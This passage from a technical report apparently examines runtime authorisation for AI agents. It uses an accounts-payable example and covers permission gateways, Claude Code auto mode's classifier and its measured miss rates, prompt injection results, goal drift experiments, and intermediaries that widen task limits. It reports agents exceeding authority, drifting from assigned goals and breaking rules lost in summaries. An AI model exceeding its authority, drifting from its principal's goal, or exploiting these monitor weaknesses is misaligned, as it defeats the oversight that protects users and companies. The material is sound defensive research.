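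But restraint doesn't always make an agent less useful. The agents in OverAct called slightly more of the tools they needed when they were given an exact list of tools. OpenHands had the fewest violations and the highest completion rate. The loss of usefulness seems to come mainly from limits that don't fit the task. The finance department can write suitable limits for the June job but not for the supplier-cost question, where the objection is correct and some loss is unavoidable.

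The loss is smaller if the agent has wide freedom to investigate but very little freedom to act. Most of the value of the supplier-cost job comes from finding the double billing, the surcharge and the cheaper courier, and the agent can find all three without sending an email or changing an order. This division works less well when the agent has to act in order to investigate, as when a programmer has to change code to find out why it fails. In that case, a disposable copy of the system can give the agent similar freedom.

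Who bears the risk also matters. The head of finance may reasonably let an agent read more of her own department's records than it needs, since she gets the benefit and can judge the risk. She can't make that choice for a supplier whose confidential prices the agent might reveal, and OpenAI couldn't make it for the Australian government.

After the agent reports its findings, much of the remaining work is no longer open-ended. For example, the task "Draft a refund request for the March invoice that the packaging firm billed twice" has a definite goal, one supplier and one document to produce, so the finance department can write a record for it as easily as for the June job.

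## Checking actions against the model while the agent works

The intent record, the data limits and the rule on matching protect the company only if a program applies them to each call before the tool runs. For the accounts-payable agent, the gateway can do this by working out what the proposed call would do, comparing that effect with the intent model, and deciding whether to let the call run.

Suppose the agent proposes two tool calls. One creates a payment draft of 4,800 euros for an invoice dated 19 June, and the other exports the ledger for June. The agent's static permissions allow both.

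| Check | Payment draft of 4,800 euros | Ledger export |
|---|---|---|
| Real effect | A new draft; no money moves until a person approves it | A copy of every June entry in a separate file |
| Intent record | Permitted action, June invoice, under 5,000 euros with tax, first draft for this invoice | Forbidden effect |
| Data limits | The account number comes from the supplier's record and goes only into the draft | Includes entries the job doesn't need |
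| Behaviour profile | The agent has already found a match for this invoice | No such step in the June job |
| Decision | Allow and log | Refuse and log |

Small changes in the facts would change the first decision. If 4,800 euros is the price before 19% tax, the invoice comes to 5,712 euros and the payment rules require a hold. If the supplier normally bills about 300 euros, the draft breaks no rule, but a learned profile could flag it for someone to review later.

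The export does not match the record even if the agent has a helpful reason for it, such as searching the ledger for duplicate invoices.

When the comparisons disagree, the strictest verdict should win:

decision = strictest of (record, data limits, profile)

Each check returns one of four verdicts, in order of strictness: "allow", "allow and flag", "ask" or "refuse". Averaging verdicts from different checks would let a flawless sequence of steps make up for a payment to the wrong account. A check based on a learned profile should only flag or ask, because such profiles raise many false alarms when violations are rare.

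### What a call would really do

The first row of the table is correct only if the payment system holds each draft until a person approves it. If the system released all drafts automatically every night, creating a draft would amount to making a payment, and forbidding `approve_payment` would not prevent it. Whoever sets up the gateway therefore has to find out what each tool does in this company.

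Effects are harder to predict for coding agents, because a short command can run a long script. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes the same command in two projects. In one, the command deletes only the build files, but in the other it deletes the source code and its history. Each project's own script determines what the command deletes, so nobody could tell from the command alone which would happen.

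The Caper system runs each command before deciding whether to keep its effects. It takes a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace, switches off the network and records what the command does. A short report lists the changed files, attempted connections, output and any credentials the command read. A language model compares this report with the user's task. If the model approves, Caper keeps the new state. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

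On 682 programming tasks, 6.7% of runs with Caper ended in harm, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for six other systems. The difference was larger on 102 tasks in which the harm lay inside a tool that the command called, with 7.8% of Caper's runs ending in harm, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% for the others. Caper blocked only 1% of harmless versions of the same tasks, while checks that read only the text tended to block harmful and harmless versions alike. Each system ran each task only once, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

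This method works only for effects that the system can undo. Restoring a snapshot cannot recall an email that has reached a supplier. For such actions, the company needs a draft stage or a preflight like the one in Zhu and Wang's gateway.

### Refusing, asking and logging

Refusing an action is appropriate when the record already rules it out, as it does for the export. Asking makes sense when the record doesn't settle whether the action is allowed, for instance if an invoice dated 30 June arrives with a corrected version dated 1 July.

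Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, proposes a specification that also lets the system defer an action until it has more information, or modify it. Deferral suits an unusual action that may well be legitimate, such as a password change outside the normal maintenance period. Modification needs more care, because if the gateway reduced a draft from 5,712 to 5,000 euros to stay within the ceiling, the company would underpay the supplier.

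Logging alone does not protect the company from irreversible actions. If the gateway records the ledger export but lets it run, the finance department can find out the next morning but can't undo it. Tests before deployment are not enough either, because an agent may pass all of them and then meet an invoice unlike any in the tests.

Logs are still necessary for rules that a system can test only at the end of the job. If an agent opens a purchase order it doesn't need, a log entry is probably enough, since stopping the agent would do more harm than the extra reading.

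### The case for fixed rules

A fixed rule always gives the same verdict on the same call. It therefore has the same advantages as a handwritten tool list, and the finance department can test it on an earlier month's calls.

In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) objected to using AI for such checks. He remained unconvinced by protections against prompt injection that rely on AI, "since they're non-deterministic by nature". He preferred a sandbox that restricts file access and network connections by fixed rules.

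*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for his description. When given the same questions again, the five protection systems tested repeated only 91% to 98% of their verdicts. All five depended on a language model, either to judge each call or to write the rules or program that the system checked the call against. A company that has a model write its rules therefore gets predictable decisions only if it reuses the approved version.

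However, a predictable rule can consistently allow the wrong actions. In one task from the same study, a user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment to 1,200. A rule that permits the tool for changing standing orders would also let the agent set the payment to 12,000 or change a different order. To be useful, the rule has to specify the exact payment and amount.

To measure this kind of gap, the researchers took 97 honest tasks from AgentDojo and generated calls that each task didn't need. They then asked each system whether it would allow those calls. Their main score is

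leakage = total weight of unneeded calls allowed ÷ total weight of unneeded calls tested

The weight is 1 for a harmless read and rises to 27 for an irreversible action that affects money or another person. Suppose a check for the June job allows one unneeded read but refuses one call to `approve_payment`. Its leakage is 1 ÷ 28, or about 0.04. If it refused the read and allowed the payment call, the leakage would be 27 ÷ 28, or about 0.96.

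Leakage was 0.355 with a list of permitted tools. Rules that also fixed the exact values reduced it to 0.002, but they refused 9% of the calls that a typical task needed. The researchers took those values from the benchmark's answer key, and no company has such a key for an open-ended request. For the June job, the company's own purchase orders and supplier records come close to one.

Even exact rules can't enforce a limit if no field holds the information it depends on. Suppose the clerk adds, "Leave out anything we're arguing about with the supplier." If the record has no field for disputes, a draft for a disputed delivery of broken chairs passes every comparison.

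### The case for a language model as judge

A language model can connect the clerk's sentence about disputes with a payment for replacement chairs. It can also judge actions that nobody foresaw, which is most useful for jobs like answering the question about supplier costs.

In the tests by Sharma and colleagues, a model that judged each call did well against systems that enforce rules or programs written by a model. The results below used Claude Sonnet 5 to make the judgements or write the rules:

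| System | How it decides | Leakage | Needed calls allowed | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | A model judges each call | 0.081 | 96% | −11 points |
| CaMeL | Checks where data came from, using a program a model wrote | 0.090 | 70% | −22 points |
| Progent | Rules a model writes and updates during the task | 0.103 | 90% | 0 points |
| AC4A | Rules a model writes once per task | 0.111 | 72% | −35 points |

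Permission Assistant allowed the correct rent payment and refused three wrong amounts. Progent allowed all four amounts, while CaMeL refused all four. The leakage figures are too close to rank the systems reliably, and 73% of the labels marking calls as needed or unneeded rest on the researchers' own criteria. But the rent payment results show that checking a written rule is not always stricter than asking a model.

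The judge model's errors are harder to anticipate than a rule's. If the judge reads the supplier's invoice, an instruction hidden there could mislead both it and the agent, but without the invoice it may lack a fact it needs for a good decision.

In ordinary cases, models and people usually agree on what a request authorises. In a validation sample for *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a model and a person agreed in 97% of cases on whether an agent had exceeded its authority. One disagreement showed that a model may treat something in the surrounding context as part of the request when a person reads the request more narrowly. Such an error is worrying because it widens the scope of what the agent is allowed to do.

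A sensible design, such as Haryanto's, applies fixed rules first and then lets the model make the decision stricter but never looser. The model can then stop the draft for the broken chairs, but it can't approve the ledger export. It still interrupts legitimate work when it wrongly refuses an action.

### How auto mode reads consent

Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented deployed system in which a model decides whether a user has authorised an action. Anthropic launched it for its coding agent on 24 March 2026. Without it, the agent asks the user to approve commands one by one, or the user switches off the prompts. OpenAI's Codex has a similar option, in which a separate review model makes binding decisions, according to *AuthorityLens* (2026).

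Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three levels of checking. Tools that only read or search run freely, as do actions that match a user's narrow permission rules. Edits to files inside the project also skip the classifier, since a programmer can normally review and reverse them. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier, a language model that allows or blocks them.

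The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. It doesn't see the contents of files or web pages either, so instructions hidden there can't reach it directly. But if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

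Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. Including the agent's messages and the tool results made it worse at detecting actions that went too far. When shown only the tool calls, it let the fewest dangerous actions through but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. The classifier therefore needs the user's own words to recognise legitimate work.

The classifier compares an action with a list of dangerous types, then checks whether a permitted exception applies, and then whether the user authorised the action. Its instructions treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an order. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the classifier should block the cancellation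 because the job might belong to someone else. The accounts-payable agent would make the same mistake if the clerk asked it to pay "the printing firm" and it picked one of two firms with similar names.

After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and may try a safer approach. If it is refused three times in a row, or twenty times in a session, the system brings in the user. This stops the agent from retrying indefinitely. After a single wrong refusal, the agent usually needs only one more attempt.

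#### The results of March 2026

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes or a no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model checks that action again with more careful reasoning.

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000) | Actions beyond the user's intent missed (of 52) | Artificial data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
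| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through. The harmless actions came from the ordinary work of Anthropic's employees, and the 52 dangerous ones came from real sessions in which an employee had refused an action or someone had flagged it afterwards. If about nine of the 52 got through, the true rate of missed dangerous actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%, because the sample is small.

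The 0.4% rate is low enough for ordinary use, but at the violation rate assumed in the earlier base-rate example, it would still produce about 400 wrong refusals for every 17 correct ones.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. One user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier took this to cover overwriting the project's shared history. In other cases, it treated the approval of one action as permission for a similar one later.

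Judging whether the user consented to an action is harder than recognising that the action is dangerous, because a short request rarely states how far the permission extends. Zhu and Wang found a similar weakness in models that wrote intent certificates. The models identified the type of action far more often than its limits. If the clerk wrote "sort out the June payments", a model could easily classify approving a payment as risky and still treat it as something she had asked for. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions to solve the problem, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

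The intent record helps most here because it lists approval as a forbidden effect, so the gateway doesn't have to infer whether "sort out" includes it.

### How well people do the same job

Claude Code users approve nearly every prompt, so a miss rate of 17% is less alarming than it would be if the usual alternative were careful human review. The approval rate was 93% in the March article and 97% in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August. Most prompts are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness.

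An experiment gives more direct evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks through a research vendor. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

| Dangerous commands | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
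| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both auto mode and the tester would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers also got worse as a session went on, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had less reason to be careful than people at work because they were using a test environment instead of their own projects. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas auto mode's most common known failure is recognising that a command is dangerous but misjudging whether it was authorised. The 89% therefore doesn't show that auto mode had become better at judging consent since March.

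Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, not because it is unsafe, so the rates don't measure vigilance alone. The difference still supports asking the head of accounts payable to review one intent record for June instead of approving hundreds of calls.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. Also, a language model graded the sessions.

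According to the August article, auto mode now receives more information about the project, such as whether a destination for code is public or private. There are also some actions, including sending secrets outside, that the classifier should never approve, even if the user asks. After changes like these, it missed 7% of artificial attacks in tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, down from 12%. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

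### Independent tests

Anthropic developed auto mode, chose most of these tests and benefits from good results. Outside researchers have produced a less favourable picture.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 requests for software operations work. Each request had a clear goal but was deliberately vague about the target, the extent or the risk. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised.

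Part of the problem was that auto mode doesn't send edits inside the project to the classifier, and these made up 93 of the 253 actions. But the classifier also missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions among the 160 it checked, and it blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to a different kind of workload. They ran the test in spring, before the improvements Anthropic described in August.

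With error rates as far apart as 17% and 70%, quoting a single figure for such a system would be misleading. The classifier infers consent from the user's words, so it has less information when the user doesn't state the limits. A written record of those limits should help, though AmPermBench doesn't measure by how much.

The *Ajar* study tested auto mode with a newer model and reported a leakage of 0.301, much closer to the leakage of a list of tool names than to that of the other four systems. Auto mode looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, so it lets through many harmless calls that a task doesn't need. But the leakage score gives those calls little weight, which suggests that auto mode also allowed some serious ones. By one measure, it was the least obstructive of the five systems, refusing at most 8 of 316 legitimate calls. Sharma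 and colleagues could test it only on calls that the agent agreed to make.

The evidence on prompt injection is also mixed. None of the 720 attempts by an outside company that Anthropic commissioned succeeded against three Claude models with auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models without it, so the test could hardly show what auto mode adds. Later in August, an independent researcher reported that attempts succeeded in most of a handful of runs, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*.

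### Permitted steps that are unsafe together

A check that considers one call at a time can approve every step of a harmful sequence. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) describes a case with two legitimate tools. One reads a database, and the other updates a project page on GitHub, an outside website for sharing code. The system allows each tool by itself but refuses the update if it would send database records to GitHub.

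ToolGuardian first turns what it knows about each tool into simple facts, for example that one tool reads sensitive data and another sends data outside. It adds facts about the task and the steps the agent has already taken. A rule can then refer to several facts at once:

refuse if the agent has read sensitive data ∧ the next call sends data outside ∧ the task doesn't permit that transfer

The researchers wrote 20 scenarios, 12 with a single step and eight with several. They applied the same policy in three ways, using formal logic rules, ordinary program code and a language model with detailed instructions. All three got every scenario right.

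They then removed parts of the policy:

| Version | Single steps correct | Sequences correct | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three, with the full policy | 12 of 12 | 8 of 8 | 20 of 20 |
| Program code without rules on combinations | 12 of 12 | 4 of 8 | 16 of 20 |
| Language model without detailed rules | Not reported separately | Not reported separately | 15 of 20 |

Without the rules on combinations, the program still judged each individual step correctly but allowed four harmful sequences. The language model, given the same facts but fewer instructions, refused four legitimate scenarios and allowed one harmful one. A company that uses a language model as judge therefore still has to write down which combinations matter.

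The perfect scores are weak evidence of how often ToolGuardian would succeed elsewhere. Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios alongside the rules, and they acknowledge that the result shows agreement between the two rather than broad coverage. The sequences were also short. In real work, an agent might read a bank account number in the morning, summarise it in a note and use the note hours later, so the system would have to keep track of where the number came from.

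Checking combinations while the agent works, as Noyan suggested, still requires a precise rule about what counts as sensitive. Suppose the accounts-payable agent had to email each supplier when its payment was due. Every supplier record contains both an email address and a bank account, so a rule that blocked all email after a call to `read_supplier` would stop the first message. The gateway should instead block only messages that contain data from the bank account field.

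## Revising the model in long tasks and when work is handed on

The gateway compares each call with a record that someone approved before the work began, and that record may fit less well the longer the job runs. Suppose the June job takes nine days because some purchase orders arrive late. On the third day, the accounts-payable agent finds that one supplier has taken over another, and that 14 invoices cite orders the company placed with the old firm. The record doesn't cover that firm's file. On the fifth day, the clerk writes that cash is short and the ceiling is now 3,000 euros. By the eighth day, only one invoice remains, but the agent can still read the bank details of every supplier that sent a June invoice.

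The record now leaves out a file the agent needs, states the wrong ceiling and permits more than the remaining work requires. If nobody updates it, the gateway will keep the agent from reading the old firm's file but allow a draft of 4,100 euros that the clerk no longer wants.

### Users who change their minds

The clerk could tell the agent about the new ceiling, but agents often keep following instructions that the user has replaced. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) turned 125 tasks, such as coding, maths and database queries, into conversations in which a simulated user adds, replaces and withdraws requirements. Eight models completely solved 58% to 64% of the tasks when they received the final request in a single message, but only 18% to 26% when they had to work it out from the conversations in which the requirements changed most.

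Conversation length explains little of this. Extra turns without changes lowered the average score from 0.778 to 0.734, while the same number of turns with changes lowered it to 0.469. A separate program that kept a list of the requirements still in force raised one model's score from 0.367 to 0.467, and even a perfect list raised it only to 0.549.

Current models have similar trouble on the web. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DynaRev*, tested five of them, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on 181 tasks in which the user revises the goal midway. A user looking for a daytime flight might later accept an overnight one if it saves more than 150 dollars. The models met every requirement in 28% to 43% of tasks, and they adjusted their behaviour properly straight after a revision only about two-thirds of the time. Revisions can't explain all of the failures, since each task has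 about seven requirements and delivering them midway had mixed effects.

The clerk's new ceiling should therefore go in a new version of the record, so that the gateway can enforce it even if the agent still follows the old ceiling.

### Limits that drop out of the conversation

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text, so agent software regularly replaces older messages with a summary. If the summary leaves out a rule, the agent no longer has that rule.

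Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. After a long stretch of ordinary work, the models received a request that would break the rule. With the full conversation available, no model broke a rule in 189 runs. After the conversation had been summarised once, the models broke a rule in 30% of runs. The rate was 0% for GLM-5.1 but 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. In a check on five of the models, the agents never broke a rule that remained in the summary, but broke 38% of those that did not.

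Violations of an organisation's own rules rose most, from 0% to 50%, compared with 6% for general safety rules. This is because models refuse some harmful requests even without being told to, but no model would guess a rule such as a payment ceiling of 3,000 euros.

Repeating the rule word for word after each summary brought violations back to zero. Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, though, and longer ones preserved more of the rules, so the 30% figure may be too high for software that writes longer summaries. A gateway that stores the record outside the conversation avoids the problem for anything in the record, but not for advice that exists only in the conversation, such as a warning that a supplier often bills twice.

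### Telling a legitimate change from drift

An agent needs to change its plan when, for example, another firm takes over a supplier, but it has no fixed limits if it may also revise its own task. *Goal drift* means that an agent moves away from the goal its principal gave it. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) calls the distinction between drift and acceptable adaptation an open challenge, with no standard criterion.

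*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) defines task drift as a change in the governing objective that no authenticated source has authorised. An agent fixing a login fault is refining its task if it also updates a related security library, but it has drifted if it goes on to speed up unrelated database queries. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses the same distinction and adds that an agent has no authority to set its own objectives.

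The library example also shows why the goal alone can't settle the matter. Updating the library serves the goal, but if other teams use it, the agent may need their permission. Four questions cover both the goal and the permission:

1. Who caused the change? It may come from a principal, from a fact the agent found, from text somebody else wrote, or from the agent itself.
2. Does the original goal still hold?
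3. Does the change need any tool, data or effect that the record doesn't allow?
4. If so, who may grant it? The clerk can do so within the mission, and the head of accounts payable can change the mission. The agent can do neither.

| Change in the June job | Cause | Goal still holds? | New authority? | What should happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading supplier records before purchase orders | Agent | Yes | No | Continue |
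| Lowering the ceiling to 3,000 euros | Clerk | Yes | No | Update the record at once |
| Reading orders placed with the firm that was taken over | A new fact | Yes | Yes | Ask, and continue with other invoices |
| Adding May's invoices | Clerk | No, it is wider | Yes | Write a new task record within the mission |
| Skipping a rival's invoices, as one supplier's invoice demands | Supplier | No | No | Ignore the demand and flag the invoice |
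| Searching for cheaper suppliers | Agent | No | Yes | Stop |

Even a limit that only narrows the agent's job has to come from a principal. If the agent accepted every such limit, a supplier could delay a rival's payment by demanding that the agent skip the rival's invoices.

When a user explicitly changes the task, the monitor in *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) restarts with the new task as its reference. It also doesn't count an agent's request for more authority as drift. Counting such requests against the agent would be a mistake, because the company wants the agent to ask.

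#### Checking a new plan before it takes effect

A program can answer some of these questions if the task is structured enough. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) requires authorisation for every change of subgoal. In its example, an agent diagnosing a failed software release may select an unreviewed version and may send live traffic to a version, but it must not send traffic to unreviewed code. After selecting the unreviewed version, the agent replaces its subgoal with "production responds" and drops the review. Each remaining step is on the list of permitted actions, so checking each call separately would allow them all.

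Their checker compares the new plan with what the old one still allowed:

K_new ⊆ K_old ∩ L_left

K_new is the set of action sequences the new plan could produce, K_old is the set the current subgoal permits, and L_left is the set the whole task still permits after the steps already taken. The new plan passes this part of the check only if it can produce no sequence that the other two sets exclude. Achieving the new subgoal must also count towards the old one. In the June job, the agent couldn't replace "every invoice has a draft or a hold" with "the agent has read every invoice", which is easier to achieve but leaves the suppliers unpaid.

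The checker can allow the change, deny it, fail to reach a decision, or require a new authorisation because the policy or a relevant fact has changed since the last was given. This last outcome deals with stale records. For example, if a supplier's bank details change on the sixth day, any approval that relied on the old details lapses before the next draft. A change to the root task must involve the principal and starts a new run.

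In 96 matched test cases, the system prevented every forbidden outcome in the 48 that drifted and completed all 48 harmless ones. A checker that looked only at sequences of actions let every operation through in 11 of the drifted cases, where the fault lay in the resources, in outdated evidence or in how separate pieces of work were combined. The cases are small and synthetic, with a finite list of possible actions. Zhu and Wang rule out free text as a source of authority, so somebody still has to approve a structured version of the task. An open-ended question about supplier costs would be hard to structure this way.

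### How far agents drift in experiments

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. The standing instructions set one goal, such as keeping emissions low, while emails and news articles pushed the agent towards another, such as profit. The drift score compares the share of its budget that the agent invests in line with its goal with the share it invests when there is no pressure:

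drift = share without pressure − share with pressure

If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. Zero means no drift, and 1 is the maximum.

In a second version, the agent first pursued the other goal as a means to an end and then had to switch back. Here the researchers also measured drift through inaction, where the agent kept investments it should have sold.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the fund experiment with newer models and also had them continue runs that a weaker model had started. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule to follow across 12 requests, while the code comments contained arguments against it.

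| Experiment | Models | Length | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arike and colleagues: pressure, with a brief statement of the goal | Four from 2024 | 30 steps | 0.51 to 0.93 away from profit; 0.25 to 0.37 away from low emissions |
| Arike and colleagues: switching back | The same four | Up to 64 steps, then 10 more | Close to zero for Claude 3.5 Sonnet; substantial for GPT-4o mini after only 16 steps |
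| Menon and colleagues: pressure | GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and others from 2025 | 30 steps | About zero |
| Menon and colleagues: continuing GPT-4o mini's run | The same newer models | 10 steps after its 30 | Several adopted its drift; GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini kept to the goal |
| Saebo and colleagues: speed against security | GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok Code Fast 1 | 12 requests | GPT-5 mini broke its rule in 100% of runs by the ninth request; the others rarely did |

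Length alone doesn't seem to cause drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most drift scores fell sharply. They suspect that agents copy the pattern of their own earlier actions, although most of the correlations behind this idea weren't statistically significant. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes an even longer test, in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens (word fragments). Every model had some runs that went badly wrong, and these failures had no clear link to how full the model's memory was. A company therefore can't rely on a fixed amount of text to decide when an agent needs checking.

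Agents drifted more through inaction than through action. An accounts-payable agent that learns of the lower ceiling might draft new payments correctly but leave the previous day's 4,100-euro drafts in the queue. The new version of the record should state what happens to work the agent has already done.

In another test, Menon and colleagues replaced the goal in the agent's standing instructions halfway through a run without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently carried on with the old goal, while the GPT and Gemini models switched to the new one. Whoever updates the June record should therefore also tell the agent about the change.

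In the coding study, drift was mostly in one direction. GPT-5 mini gave up a rule that favoured speed when comments appealed to security, but it seldom gave up a security rule for speed. A company might welcome this, except when it has a good reason to use the faster method. The agents in all three studies faced a simple choice between two goals, often under constant pressure, and none of the models was newer than 2025. The results therefore show how drift can happen, but they do not show how often it would happen to an agent matching invoices.

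### Four ways to renew authority

The narrowest option is to issue a separate permission for each step. The June job takes 2,000 calls, five for each of 400 invoices, and software can issue a permission for each call in moments. This leaves little for a thief to steal and no unused permissions at the end. But if the software issues permissions automatically based on an outdated record, they will all be outdated too.

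Renewal at stage boundaries lets somebody check the facts again. In the June job, the agent could first read and match all the invoices. After a review, it would get permission to draft payments for the matched ones and lose access to the other records. As with a split request, the agent cannot draft payments while it reads text from outsiders. But it also cannot draft any payments until it has finished matching, and an error found during drafting may send the job back a stage.

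The company can also approve the agent's plan. Users of one coding agent rejected plans far more often than single actions, perhaps because they read plans more closely. But *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that a plan doesn't ensure reliable execution, and that drift builds up from steps that each look plausible.

Automatic expiry requires the least attention and protects against jobs that everybody has forgotten, but the right period is hard to choose. A five-minute limit would require 120 renewals in a ten-hour job, while a one-month limit would also cover July's invoices. Expiry also does not correct a record that was wrong from the start. When the agent resumes after a pause, its counts must carry over. Otherwise, a new record that allows one draft per invoice could lead to a second draft for each invoice the agent had already handled.

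#### The cost of 400 approvals

Suppose a person must confirm the draft for each of June's 400 invoices. Reading a draft takes 30 seconds, and each interruption takes another minute from the person's other work.

| | One confirmation per invoice | One approval per batch of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 400 | 8 |
| Reading | 3 hours 20 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Interruptions | 6 hours 40 minutes | 8 minutes |
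| Total | 10 hours | 3 hours 28 minutes |
| Most that one careless approval lets through | 5,000 euros | 250,000 euros |

Confirming drafts in batches reduces interruptions but not reading time. If the gateway marks five unusual drafts in each batch and the reader checks only those, reading takes 20 minutes and the total falls to 28 minutes. An error in any of the other 360 drafts would get through, so the gateway has to be reliable at marking drafts that contain errors. Confirming drafts one at a time isn't necessarily safer, since the reader's attention fades over hundreds of prompts.

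It also helps to ask only about actions with outside effects. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes. Only two had outside effects. One renamed an account and the other sent a message to the wrong person, so a reviewer would have needed to see only those two.

### Handing work to another agent

Suppose the accounts-payable agent passes the supplier lookups to a second agent with the message "Get me the details for these suppliers". The second agent has no way to distinguish this from a message written by a person. In Claude Code, as Anthropic explains, the first agent's instruction replaces the user's message, so whatever it requests looks fully authorised. If the first agent has drifted from its task or picked up a hidden instruction, the second will treat the resulting request as its principal's wish.

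The original limits therefore have to travel with the task, and each hand-over may only narrow them:

scope of the receiver ⊆ scope of the sender

The second agent might get `read_supplier` for 40 named suppliers, permission to return only whether each account matches the invoice, and one hour to finish. It doesn't need `create_payment_draft`, although the first agent has it.

Narrowing each piece of work isn't enough. If the first agent gives the same invoice to two helpers, and each may make one draft per invoice, the supplier can get two drafts even though both helpers obeyed their limits. Zhu and Wang therefore require the helpers' combined resources to stay within the sender's limit. In practice, the gateway should keep one count for the whole job.

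The history passed on with the task also matters. Several models copied a weaker agent's drift when they continued its run, but a summary may leave out rules. It seems safer to send the record word for word with the verified results so far, without the sender's full conversation. Menon and colleagues didn't test that arrangement, and in a second setting, a simulated emergency room, most models recovered well even with the full history.

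#### Checks at both ends

Claude Code's auto mode checks a hand-over twice. When the first agent delegates work, its classifier compares the assignment with what the user asked for and can refuse it. This is the best time to check, because the assignment can still be recognised as the agent's own choice.

The second check happens when the helper returns its results. A helper that began with a proper task may have read something that redirected it, so the classifier reviews everything it did. If the classifier finds a problem, it attaches a warning to the results but doesn't withhold them. The first agent then decides how to use them, which is a weak safeguard if the helper has already changed something. Anthropic's article gives no separate error rates for the two checks. The classifier is known to have difficulty judging how far a user's consent extends, which would affect the first check.

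### Attacks across several hops

A task may pass through several companies' systems before anybody acts on it. *Security Considerations and Requirements for Intent-Based Requests in Agentic Systems*, an Internet-Draft by Jiang, Li and colleagues, all at Huawei, analyses this case, where several parties translate a goal and pass it on. The draft is informational, doesn't carry IETF consensus, and defines no protocol or message format.

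Jiang and colleagues describe two attacks. In the first, a malicious app on a user's phone fakes a request from the user, and a remote service makes a purchase or discloses data without checking who asked. They recommend checking the request's origin and the user's consent on the phone, since later systems can't tell whether the user was present. The phone then sends proof of this check with the request, and the final service verifies it.

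In the second attack, the request is genuine, but a system along the way widens its limits. For the June job, an intermediary might change the ceiling from 5,000 to 50,000 euros before passing the task to the payment service. Encrypting the connections doesn't prevent this, because the intermediary has to decrypt the message to do its work. The draft therefore ties the limits to the original request so that intermediaries can't alter them unnoticed. A system that rewrites the task may narrow the limits but never widen them, and the final service compares the action with the original limits.

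An instruction can also change meaning without an attacker. "June's invoices" might become "invoices received in June" at one handoff and "invoices open in June" at the next. The draft distinguishes between a broken limit, such as a payment over the ceiling, and a missing control, such as an approval step that nobody carried out. Like a skipped match, a missing control leaves no suspicious entry in the log.

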